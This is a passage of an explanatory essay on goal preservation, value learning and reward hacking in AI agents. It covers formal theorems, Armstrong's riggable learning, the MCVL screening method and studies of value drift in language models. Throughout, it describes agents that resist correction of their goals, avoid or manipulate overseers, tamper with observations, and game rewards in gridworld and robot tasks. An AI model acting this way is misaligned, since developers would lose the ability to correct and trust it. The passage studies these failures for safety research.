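For a realistic agent, high performance by the original utility function u₁ is, as the authors admit, nearly tautological, since that is what it maximises. The theorem adds that every later version will also act optimally by u₁, even though each version could have chosen a quite different successor. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. Suppose the policy now in charge acts optimally by u₁. It has to choose a move and a successor.
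2. Suppose some possible successor would act worse than the original policy after a certain observation.
3. The agent gives every observation some chance of happening, so this flaw lowers the expected value of choosing that successor. If the observation has a 1% chance and the mistake would cost 2, the loss is 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018.
4. The agent could make the same move and choose the original policy as its successor, without that loss.
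5. An optimal policy therefore won't choose the flawed successor. The one it does choose acts optimally too, and the argument starts again from there.

The proof assumes that the first policy is optimal and that the agent knows what each change would do. It also assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about its surroundings depend directly on which changes it has made. The conclusion covers only situations the agent reaches, so a successor might be badly prepared for ones its predecessor knew would never arise.

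The theorem doesn't rule out harmless self-modification, such as an agent rewriting its code to run faster. Designers might have tried to get the same safety by making the utility function punish all self-modification, but that would rule out useful changes too. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the chessboard software so that it reports wins that never happened, because that would change what the program observes and leave u₁ the same.

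"Harmless" also means harmless as measured by u₁. If the designers made a mistake in u₁, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also turn itself into one that no longer explores, because trying things at random usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

### Hibbard's proposition and the place of learning

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier given a mathematical version of Omohundro's verbal argument for goal preservation, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Hibbard considers an agent that chooses both its next action and its next policy to maximise expected utility. He proves that it never changes its policy, and so never changes its utility function. The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were better, then after some observation that policy would have to choose a better action and next policy than the original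 would. But the original, by definition, always chooses the best available pair.

Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped the last assumption. In the chess example, the ignorant version of the program values keeping and changing its goal equally, at 6. Requiring a strict improvement would make it keep its goal, even though it doesn't know what the change would do. The realistic version doesn't need this requirement.

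Hibbard argues that his result still allows the agent to learn better ways of predicting the world, even though its prediction method is part of its policy. In his view, the agent can't judge a new method by looking forward, because it would have to use its old method to do so. It has to look back and see which method fits its history best. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) treats such learning as part of the agent's definition, so the agent never has to choose it as an action. The definition can include changes to the utility function in the same way.

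The best-known proposal of this kind came from the researcher Daniel Dewey in 2011. As LessWrong's *Value learning* quotes him, he would give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, which depends on the agent's history. The agent scores a history h by the weighted sum

u′(h) = Σ P(u | h) × u(h)

taken over all the functions u in the pool. As the agent sees more, some functions gain weight and others lose it. Hibbard points out that u′ is itself a single utility function that never changes. An agent that maximises it seems to revise its values, but it can also be described as following one fixed goal, roughly "do whatever the evidence shows to be valuable".

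Dewey's agent is a formal counterpart to the reasoner who welcomes reflective revision, because it treats its values as its best guess about what is worth doing. It can protect its goal, as Omohundro predicted, and still let its opinions about value change. But it must settle in advance what counts as evidence about value, and Land's pill might change that standard as well.

### Two mistakes about cake and death

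Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how easily designers can get a value learner wrong. In his example, adapted from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns equal probability to cake and death being the right thing to value, and it can ask its programmers, whose answer will settle the question.

If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it expects each answer half the time and will then act on the one it gets. Suppose it scores these outcomes by its present, evenly split values. One cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth only 1 on average, and the agent doesn't ask.

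So far, the agent has judged its future actions by its current values. Everitt and colleagues recommend this, but Armstrong considers it an error and calls it the naive version of the problem. If the agent instead scores each outcome by the values that the answer would support, one cake counts as a full 1 and three deaths as 3. Asking then has an expected value of 2, so the agent asks.

The conflict disappears once the agent's current utility function is specified. If it is the even split, fixed at today's values, a realistic agent will protect the split and refuse to learn. If it is Dewey's whole weighted sum, including the rule for updating the weights, a realistic agent will ask and protect its ability to ask. Everitt and colleagues are describing the first kind of design when they warn that an agent whose original function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't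 learn.

The weighted sum doesn't prevent a second mistake. Suppose the agent has worked out that its programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and make one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps weighting cake and death equally and can cause three deaths for a score of 1.5. So it avoids asking, even though it knows the answer. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up some utility to make sure it heard "cake".

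In *motivated value selection*, an agent steers its own value learning towards goals that are easy to satisfy. An agent that understands people well could do this in many ways. Armstrong mentions asking leading questions, picking a moment when someone is tired, and, at the extreme, bribing or threatening people to give the answer it wants. The agent would appear to be learning morals from people, but it would have chosen what they taught it.

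His remedy copies a rule about evidence. If you know that tomorrow you will be 90% sure of something, you should be 90% sure of it today. Similarly, an agent that knows it will be told to value cake should value cake already. In symbols, if C(u) means that u is the correct utility function, then for every action a,

E[P(C(u)) after a] = P(C(u)) now

Armstrong calls this *conservation of expected ethics*. Learning can still change the agent's values a great deal, but no action can move them in a direction the agent could predict.

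Even this isn't quite enough, because some statements mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects a score of 1.5. Then a reliable source offers to tell it which is moral, and the agent expects the answer to be "whichever is harder". After hearing that, it would make only one item, for a score of 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet it still considers cake and death equally likely to be right. To prevent this, the rule has to hold given any fact the agent might learn, including which option is easier. Armstrong isn't sure how to build an agent that meets this condition, or whether the condition is too strong to be useful.

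### Paying an agent to accept new values

Armstrong also describes a more direct design, which pays the agent exactly enough to make it indifferent to a change of goals. When it switches from utility function u to v, it receives a constant adjustment

− E(v if it switches) + E(u if it doesn't)

Suppose the agent expects to achieve 5, measured by u, if it keeps its goal and 8, measured by v, if it switches. The adjustment is −8 + 5 = −3, so the expected total from switching is 8 − 3 = 5, the same as from not switching. The agent pursues u fully until the change and v fully after it, and it gains nothing by causing or blocking the change.

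The agent doesn't care what its later self will want, so it would sacrifice anything it will later value for a tiny gain toward its present goal. Armstrong notes that it may also neglect the machinery that updates its values, or build helpers that lack that machinery. In the terms used for Gandhi and Tomas, this agent neither endorses nor opposes the change. Its programmers could therefore correct it more easily, but anyone else who could send the signal to switch could change it just as easily. The design therefore depends on the programmers having specified which signals are legitimate.

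### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong returned to the problem with colleagues at DeepMind. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn what to pursue while already pursuing it. In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer as final. Banking would bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. Whether the child really learns anything depends on what the parents would say:

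| What the child believes | Kind of learning | Effect of choosing which parent to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the answer |

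Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the world settles which reward function is right and the agent's history only gives evidence about it. Formally, if μ stands for a possible world and R for a reward function,

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

where the sum runs over all the worlds the agent thinks possible. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about μ, but they don't appear in P(R | μ). Learning is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over the possibilities, is the same whatever it does. This is essentially conservation of expected ethics.

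An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it gets the reward if the other side wins instead. The switch leaves the chances of "white should win" and "black should win" at one half each, so the learning is unriggable. But the program will press it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. As with Armstrong's mixed statements, the switch reverses the connection between the facts and the goal without changing the averages.

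Riggable learning is worse still, because it can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss in order to end up with a more convenient goal. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 that way and only 1 by asking the father, even though asking her is the worse action by either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would lead to such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions, and that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts one.

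They also trained agents on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", so an agent that asked would have to settle for the stethoscope, worth 1. If it didn't ask, it stayed evenly split and valued the money at 0.5 × 10, minus 0.1 for the step it took to get there. The agent learned to go straight to the money for 4.9 without asking. Under the reward function that the parents would have given it, it earned −0.1.

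This agent resembles Ines, who stopped reading corrections, and it developed its habit in a similar way. The researchers used Q-learning, a common algorithm that adjusts estimates of each action's value much as in the earlier examples. Over repeated trials, the agent learned to avoid its parents, without being told to, because asking them led to lower scores. The scores were low only because the answer would have changed its standards.

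To prevent this, the authors suggest tying the goal to something the agent can't affect. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the goal is instead the reward that someone *would have written* had the agent never been switched on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that about what would have been there. In the grid, they fixed the goal as what the mother would say if asked, and the agent went straight to the stethoscope.

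Uninfluenceable learning has two weaknesses, even in theory. First, it prevents the agent from steering what it learns, but doesn't guarantee that the agent learns what its designers intended. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, including the one with the switch, there is an uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of possible worlds that leads to the same behaviour. Second, the designers must work out much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People often want to be able to modify the process because they don't trust what they worked out in advance.

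The condition also fits some kinds of human reflection poorly. It assumes that the world already contains an answer for the agent to discover, and on Taylor's view there may be none for Ines to find. She could still ask whether she was steering her reflection towards a convenient result, but she couldn't use the mathematics to work out what she would have concluded without steering it.

### When legitimate learning looks like drift

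Dewey's agent considers every possible future history, which no real agent could do, so a practical version would have to approximate. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* argues that approximation brings back the incentive to stop learning.

Suppose an agent always looks only three years ahead, so its horizon moves forward each year. The essay compares it to a hedonist who takes out a loan due just after three years and plans to spend it all on pleasure. In two years he will see the repayment coming, and he will spend the third year worrying about it. To his present self, that worry only spoils a good plan, so he would do best to keep his later self from looking beyond the original three years.

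Suppose a man approximates the long-term future by looking only three years ahead. If he had designers, they would say the three-year window was meant to move forward each year. But he judges the future by his current window, so a later self with a different window has the wrong goals by his standard. He therefore has a reason to make next year's self look only two years ahead, and the following year's self only one.

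The same thing can happen to an agent that is learning values and improving a rough estimate of what its owner wants. If it cares about what the owner wants, it will welcome a better estimate. If it treats its current estimate as its goal, the improvement will look like drift, and it may stop the estimate from changing. It would then be acting as a realistic agent should under the theorem, but with the estimate wrongly used as u₁. Even without access to its own code, it might do some of this by limiting what its later self can do.

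According to the essay, an agent ought to be able to care about the real goal behind its approximation, but it is hard to design one that does. In another of the essay's suggestions, which resembles the envelope, the agent would plan with a model in which its actions can't affect how people later correct its values. The essay concedes that this looks like doublethink, since the agent may know that it can influence people, but suggests that it also resembles the way people reason about moral information. For example, a parent can decide not to count "I could talk the children into agreeing" as a point in favour of a plan.

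So an agent that refuses an update may be protecting a crude early guess from correction, by the same calculation that kept Tomas from taking the drug.

### Changes that the agent doesn't choose

In all these models, the agent picks its next utility function or decides what evidence to collect about it. Reinforcement usually involves no such decision, and developers don't normally ask an AI system to approve each training update.

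Everitt and colleagues' definitions exclude this. They define a policy as a rule that takes an entire history and returns an action, so Q-learning doesn't count as self-modification. "Take the activity with the higher estimate, and update the estimates like this" is one such rule, and it doesn't change after Tomas's first dose. His policy therefore stays the same under their definition, even though he goes from practising every evening to seeking the drug every evening.

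The theorem doesn't guarantee that Tomas will be all right, because it assumes a policy that is optimal by the original utility function. Under such a policy, someone who loved the violin would never have taken the drug. Most learning agents don't start out optimal. The theorem describes what a perfect planner with their goals would do, but doesn't guarantee that they will do the same.

It also doesn't cover changes that come from outside the agent. Everitt and colleagues consider only changes the agent makes to itself, and Hibbard assumes that the environment can't write to the agent's program, although a training process does so constantly.

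An agent that chooses its own changes may still misjudge them. Suppose the realistic chess program considers a patch to its code that it expects to raise its average score from 0.6 to 0.65. It calculates that installing the patch is worth 0.6 + 9 × 0.65 = 6.45, compared with 6 for leaving itself alone. If the patch actually makes it careless and lowers its average to 0.1, the true value is 1.5, and the careless version will then decide on the next patch. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model to agents that are not perfectly rational. Everitt and colleagues also wanted later work to drop the assumption that the agent knows what its modifications will do.

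Even an agent that plans imperfectly could try to evaluate its own training by its current utility function, but its predictions of how an experience would change its goals would themselves be learned.

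## A learning agent that screens its own experience

The theorems about self-modification assume an agent that knows what each change would do to it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the same idea to ordinary learning programs, which must learn both their forecasts and their standards from experience. Its method, MCVL, treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent. The agent estimates how it would behave if it learned from the experience, and judges that behaviour by its present estimates of reward.

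Tomas had to refuse the drug before the first dose because the dose itself would change him. An agent that uses MCVL explores as freely as any other and may well try the drug, but it decides afterwards whether to learn from the experience.

### Two forecasts and a comparison

MCVL works with learners that store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Each experience, called a *transition*, consists of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. The underlying learner in simple grid worlds is DDQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network to store its estimates. For simulated robots, it is TD3, a related algorithm that can handle continuous actions.

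Besides its value function, the agent trains a *reward model*, which predicts the immediate reward of an action. It starts with a set of experiences that contain no reward hacking. From then on, it deals with each new transition like this:

1. The agent compares the reward it received with the reward model's prediction. If they nearly agree, it stores the transition without further checks, to save time.
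2. If they disagree, the agent makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of steps. One copy trains on the stored experiences alone, and the other trains on the new transition as well.
3. The agent runs both copies from the same starting situations and scores what they do by its present estimates.
4. If the copy that learned from the transition scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the transition. Otherwise it throws the transition away and restarts the episode.
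5. The agent then takes one ordinary training step on its stored experiences, which updates the value function and the reward model.

The score of a run is

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward model, Q is the value function, γ is the discount factor and n is the length of the run. R and Q stay fixed during the comparison, and the agent averages the score over several runs.

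An early version trained only one copy of the agent, with the new transition, and compared it with the current agent. That copy sometimes scored higher only because it had trained for longer, so the screen accepted some hacks. Training a second copy for just as long removes that advantage.

The agent meets both conditions from the theory of self-modification, since it judges by its present standards and expects its changed policy to choose its future actions. But the policy that picks its actions doesn't account for the screening, so the agent, unlike the realistic agent in the theorem, has no motive to stop its developers from switching the screening off.

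### Refusing one +5 and accepting another

Opryshko and colleagues designed a small task, Box Moving, to show how the rule works. The agent walks up and down a corridor. When it steps on an arrow, a box moves in the direction of the arrow, and the aim is to move the box up. Whenever the box reaches the top, it jumps back to the centre so that the agent can keep moving it up. In the Safe version, ordinary rewards of +1 and −1 teach the agent to move the box up. The Full version adds a faulty reward of +5 each time the agent steps on a cell at the bottom. An agent that keeps returning to this cell also keeps stepping on a down-arrow, which moves the box down.

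In a third version, No-Hack, the +5 is at the top of the corridor, where collecting it doesn't interfere with moving the box up. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that two steps of moving the box up earn 1 and two steps of the hack lose 1 apart from the bonus:

| Two steps of this behaviour | Reward received | Score by present estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the box up | 1 | 1 |
| Collecting the faulty +5 and moving the box down | 4 | −1 |
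| Collecting the harmless +5 and moving the box up | 6 | 1 |

An ordinary DDQN agent compares 4 with 1 and learns the hack. The screening agent also gets the 5 the first time it steps on the faulty cell, where its reward model had predicted no reward. The copy that learns from this experience goes back and forth between the faulty cell and the down-arrow. Under the agent's current estimates, that behaviour scores −1, while the behaviour of the copy that didn't learn from the experience scores 1, so the agent discards the experience.

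The harmless +5 is just as large and surprising, but the copy that learns from it still moves the box up. Both copies therefore score 1, and the agent accepts a transition when the scores tie. In the experiment, the agent accepted every transition in this version and learned the best policy.

After that, the reward model learns that the top cell gives a reward of 5. The agent has acquired a new liking, which it could do only because acting on it involved no loss by its earlier standards.

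### Results on seven tasks

The experiments used four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with its own way to earn reward without doing the job:

| Task | Intended behaviour | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move the box up | Return again and again to the faulty cell |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a punishment cell | Cross it when no supervisor is there |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry out | Use a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
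| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds to a goal area, and no rocks | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay +10 instead of −1 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in one small region for 15 steps, for a bonus of 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hit the ground hard at speed, which sets off a faulty sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Lower the front of the body at speed, which confuses another sensor |

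The supervisor and tomato tasks come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments that *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) later reused. In the version of the supervisor task in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent that takes the shortcut with nobody watching receives a reward of 47, but its true score is 17 because the intended penalty of 30 still counts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, uses Rocks and Diamonds as its running example.

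Opryshko and colleagues compared MCVL with three other agents, using ten random seeds for each. The first was the base learner without a screen. The second, the Oracle, trained on the true reward, which no other agent had access to. The third kept the policy it had learned from the starting data, without further training.

The base learners hacked their rewards. MCVL ended with true performance comparable to the Oracle's on all seven tasks, and it reached that level sooner on three of the grid worlds. The researchers suspect that rejecting disruptive experiences early on made the tasks easier to learn. On HalfCheetah, MCVL's average was slightly below the Oracle's, though within the 95% confidence interval, perhaps because it rejected some useful experiences. MCVL did much better than the frozen policy on the robot tasks, so the screened agents had clearly kept learning.

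A more common defence penalises the agent for straying from a policy that its developers already trust. The researchers checked whether any size of penalty would rank the Oracle's policy above both the trusted policy and the hack. In Rocks and Diamonds, no size did so for any seed. In Box Moving, a suitable size existed for zero to six of the ten seeds, depending on how the researchers built the policies and measured the distance between them. When the best policy is far from the trusted one, the penalty discourages improvement as well as hacking.

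The researchers designed Box Moving and all three robot hacks themselves, and they present the results as evidence that MCVL can handle varied hacks, not as a controlled benchmark.

### How much the screen contributes

The results of a simpler agent with no screen cast some doubt on how much of this success comes from the screen. This agent fits a reward model to the clean starting data, never updates it, and trains its policy on the model's predictions instead of the rewards it receives. It matched the Oracle on five of the seven tasks, so clean data and a fixed reward model were enough for those five.

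The simpler agent failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of its ten runs ended below the Oracle's worst. Its reward model had not captured the true reward, and the agent couldn't update the model to correct it. In one Ant run, the agent found and exploited mistakes in the frozen model, so its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. The seventh task, Tomato Watering, doesn't allow a fair comparison because the screen had help there that the simpler agent lacked. The direct evidence for the screen therefore comes mainly from one task, though Opryshko and colleagues expect the screen to matter more where a small set of starting data can't capture the true reward.

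A variant that discarded every experience with a surprising reward avoided hacking but never reached the best performance, because some surprises were useful. The full method can keep a surprising experience if the policy it leads to does at least as well by the agent's current standards.

Another variant compared the policy before and after only one training step, and didn't reliably prevent hacking. One step hardly changes what the agent does, and by the time its behaviour changes, the value function and the reward model have both learned to favour the hack. Ines's approval in December was unreliable for the same reason. In Box Moving, each forecast ran for 500 training steps. Shorter forecasts slowed the hacking but didn't always stop it.

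The researchers also tried storing refused experiences with a large penalty in place of the reward, but this worked less well than discarding them. The penalties taught the forecasting copies to avoid the hack too, so the copies no longer showed where the next such experience would lead. An agent that screens experiences by their consequences needs that forecast to decide which ones to refuse.

### The 2ε guarantee

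Opryshko and colleagues prove that errors in the scores limit how bad the screen's mistakes can be. If each score is within ε of the true expected return, then compared with the copy that didn't learn from the experience, the agent always refuses an experience that would lower its true return by more than 2ε and never refuses one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

The proof only has to cover the worst case. Let ε be 1, and let the copy without the new experience have a true return of 10, so its score is at least 9.

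- If learning from the experience would lower the return to 7.9, the other copy can score at most 8.9. The agent refuses.
- If it would lower the return to only 8.1, the scores could come out at 9.1 and 9, and the agent might accept.
- If it would raise the return to 12.1, the scores are at least 11.1 with the experience and at most 11 without it. The agent accepts.

The value of ε depends on the errors in the reward model and the value function. If these are at most ε_R and ε_Q, and the agent simulates the world exactly, then

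ε ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

In Box Moving, γ is 0.95 and n is 30, so ε is 15.7 times the error in the reward model plus 0.21 times the error in the value function. A reward model error of 0.05 and a value function error of 1 would give an ε of about 1. Longer runs usually help because they rely less on the value function, which has never been trained on the forecast policies. With very short runs, the researchers sometimes saw a hack score higher than the non-hacking policy, which first had to pass through several situations with low rewards.

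The formula uses the largest errors across all situations, including those the agent has never met, and according to the paper, nothing guarantees that ε is small. The screen may do better in practice than the formula suggests, because the same estimates score both copies and many of their errors cancel. But the guarantee covers one decision at a time, so an agent that accepts a hundred experiences could lose up to 2ε on each.

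### Clean data, computing time and an honest world model

MCVL needs some experience without hacks before it can distinguish progress from hacking. Without clean training, it behaved just like the base learner. In Box Moving, some seeds avoided the hack after as few as 100 steps in the Safe version, and all ten did after 300, even though most had not yet learned the best policy there. The agent therefore needed a roughly correct idea of what counts as doing well, but it didn't have to be good at the task. For the robots, the researchers collected the starting data from random movements, which were unlikely to trigger any of the hacks.

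If the starting data already contains the mistake, the screen will protect it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model had learned to value boosts from the start, a policy of collecting them would have scored well and passed the screen.

Screening also takes computing time. In Box Moving, each check requires 1,000 extra training updates and 1,200 simulated steps. Training took 1.8 times as long for Reacher, 3 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah, even though the agent checked only surprising rewards.

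In nearly all the experiments, the agent ran its two copies in the true environment. A robot in a real kitchen would have to rely on a learned model of the kitchen instead. The researchers tested a learned model only in Box Moving, where it worked as well as the true environment. The model has to rank good and bad behaviour correctly, but it doesn't have to be exact.

In Tomato Watering, the ranking can favor the hack. If the agent's world model predicts what the agent will *see* after using the bucket, it predicts a field of watered tomatoes, and the hack gets a high score. MCVL avoided the hack only because the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. The same gap in the theorem about realistic agents let the chess program fake its wins.

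Changing only what the agent sees can weaken its screening. When the researchers showed it ten supervisors instead of one, the agent's reward predictions became much less accurate and it recognised hacks less consistently.

### When the refused experience was right

With this screen, the agent from the beginning, which did activity A and came to prefer B, would have kept preferring A. It valued A at 1 and B at 0.2. When it first tried B and received a reward of 2, it would have forecast a future of doing B. With a discount factor of 0.9, that future is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 by its present estimates, while a future of doing A is worth 10. The agent would therefore have discarded the experience, and every later experience of B as well. This protects the agent if B is an addictive drug, but it also keeps the agent eating at a worse restaurant if B is the better one across the road.

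The screen can't distinguish these cases because it judges them by the agent's present value estimates, which are what is in question. Suppose the developers of Box Moving discover that the box ought to go down and start giving a reward of +5 for moving it there. The agent receives a surprising reward for moving the box down, just as it did from the faulty cell. It forecasts a policy of moving the box down, scores that policy at −1, and refuses to learn from the reward. It would also refuse to learn from a penalty for moving the box up, because a copy that did so would stop doing what the present estimates favour.

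Developers often need to make corrections like this. Armstrong and colleagues say developers usually start with a simple reward, watch the agent find an unintended way to earn it, and then refine the reward. MCVL would help prevent the unintended behaviour but could also block the refinement. Armstrong's grid-world agent avoided asking its parents about careers, whereas an agent with MCVL might ask and then discard the answer. Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates to the reward function as a form of tampering.

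Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that "miscalibrated initial evaluators can entrench bad preferences". Under their guarantee, an evaluator whose scores are wrong by as much as 30 could still refuse an improvement worth 59. Developers can switch the screen off or retrain the reward model on better data, but they first have to notice that the agent is refusing good lessons.

The screen could work for or against someone like Owen, depending on when he started to use it. If he still knew what paying a bill was worth, he would forecast that learning from one uncomfortable morning would lead him to avoid his post, and he would refuse to learn from it. If he started after avoiding his post had become a habit, the screen would protect the habit. By then, he expects to lose 1 by starting and to gain nothing from the payment. Suppose his sister makes him pay, and he finds that paying saves him 5.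 He forecasts that learning from this would lead him to open his envelopes. His old estimates put that future at −1, below the 0 for leaving them in the drawer, so he discards the experience that could have broken his habit.

Gradual changes can get past the screen. In the grid worlds, where rewards ran from −1 to 1, the agent didn't check a reward that was within 0.05 of its prediction. If a faulty sensor added another 0.04 every week and the reward model caught up each time, the error would reach 1 after 25 weeks without triggering a check. Checking every experience would help, but the agent would be using standards that earlier changes had already shifted.

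The comparison of two futures is the most attractive part of MCVL for someone who welcomes reflective revision. The agent considers where an experience would lead before learning from it, which the simple learner that came to prefer B did not do. But it never checks whether its current estimates are right, and it keeps no record of the experiences it refuses, so it can't reconsider them after it has learned more. A more cautious design might store refused experiences, check them again whenever the reward model changes, and show them to a person. That person could notice that the agent kept refusing the same lesson and ask whether the lesson was right.

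## Language models trained by reinforcement

The learning agents described so far could do only a few things, so an observer could easily tell which they preferred. A language model can write about almost anything, so its goals are harder to identify, and it is harder still to tell whether training has changed them.

Developers train language models in stages, and only some of the stages use reward. A model first learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, developers adjust it to favour the better of two answers, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for each. The stage matters because if a model picked up its opinions from example answers, reward didn't cause the change. Preference optimisation is a borderline case because it favours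 some answers over others, as reward does, but the model needn't have written any of them.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated the effective utility functions of language models from their choices. They asked a model which of two briefly described states of the world it would prefer, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

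Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers described the utility of each outcome by a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose that less poverty has a mean of 1.0, the kayak has a mean of 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The means differ by 0.6 and the square root is also 0.6, so the model should pick less poverty with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts all the means and variances until the predictions match the model's answers as closely as possible. If no set of numbers fits well, the model has no coherent ranking.

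Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Some rankings were probably not what any developer wanted. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This would follow from Omohundro's argument, but the researchers caution that it doesn't show today's models actively resisting such changes.

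To look for drift, a researcher could fit a model's ranking of the same outcomes before and after a stage of training and compare the two rankings. She would also need to fit the earlier model's ranking twice, because two fits of an unchanged model will differ a little. A change across training would be evidence of drift only if it were larger than that difference.

Mazeika and colleagues made a comparison of this kind after deliberately changing a model's preferences. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on questions it hadn't seen in training rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, which shows that the method can detect a change in stated preferences. But the training was supervised, so the experiment doesn't show how reinforcement learning would have affected those preferences.

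### How much a fitted ranking tells us

The rankings stay similar under many superficial changes to the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs, and the fitted utilities remained highly correlated. They also found that models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. They interpret this as a way to express indifference when the question doesn't offer that option, and averaging over both orders of the outcomes converts these answers into a 50% preference.

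That interpretation is plausible, but it implies that the forced choice hides something. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a format that also lets the model answer that it has no preference or that it depends. Wording can also matter a great deal. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models from several families chose one option 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one. A ranking of 500 outcomes can be stable overall even when the answer to a particular question is not, so comparisons of a model before and after training should use more than one wording and keep each the same both times.

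A harder problem is that the ranking may have little to do with how the model behaves elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that the method works on seven recent models, with the fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Language-model judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

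The judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since the judges preferred entries written after an explicit appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to some outcomes, and when winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor.

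The appeal for effort shows that the models were not already doing their best. This answers the objection that the quality of a conscientious writer's work is a poor measure of what she cares about, because she does her best whoever benefits. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the rankings matter outside forced choices, since the largest models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. But those answers are still statements about what the model would choose. A shift in a fitted ranking therefore shows that a model's stated choices have changed, and researchers need a separate test to find out whether it now pursues something different.

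### Where in training the values change

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested models throughout training, not only at the end. They asked saved copies of each model, called *checkpoints*, 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. The drift on a topic is the change in the probability of each stance from one checkpoint to another.

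Most of the drift happened in supervised fine-tuning. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. The probability reached about its final level after 9% of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, became more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral.

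Preference optimisation usually changed the models much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. If two answers to a question about immigration are equally neutral, and one is preferred because it is clearer, training on them should do little to change the model's stance. When the researchers built pairs with clearly different values, preference optimisation did change the models, and the result depended on the method. Drift at this stage therefore depends partly on whether the preferred and rejected answers express different values. Developers may not have checked this, since they usually choose answers for other qualities.

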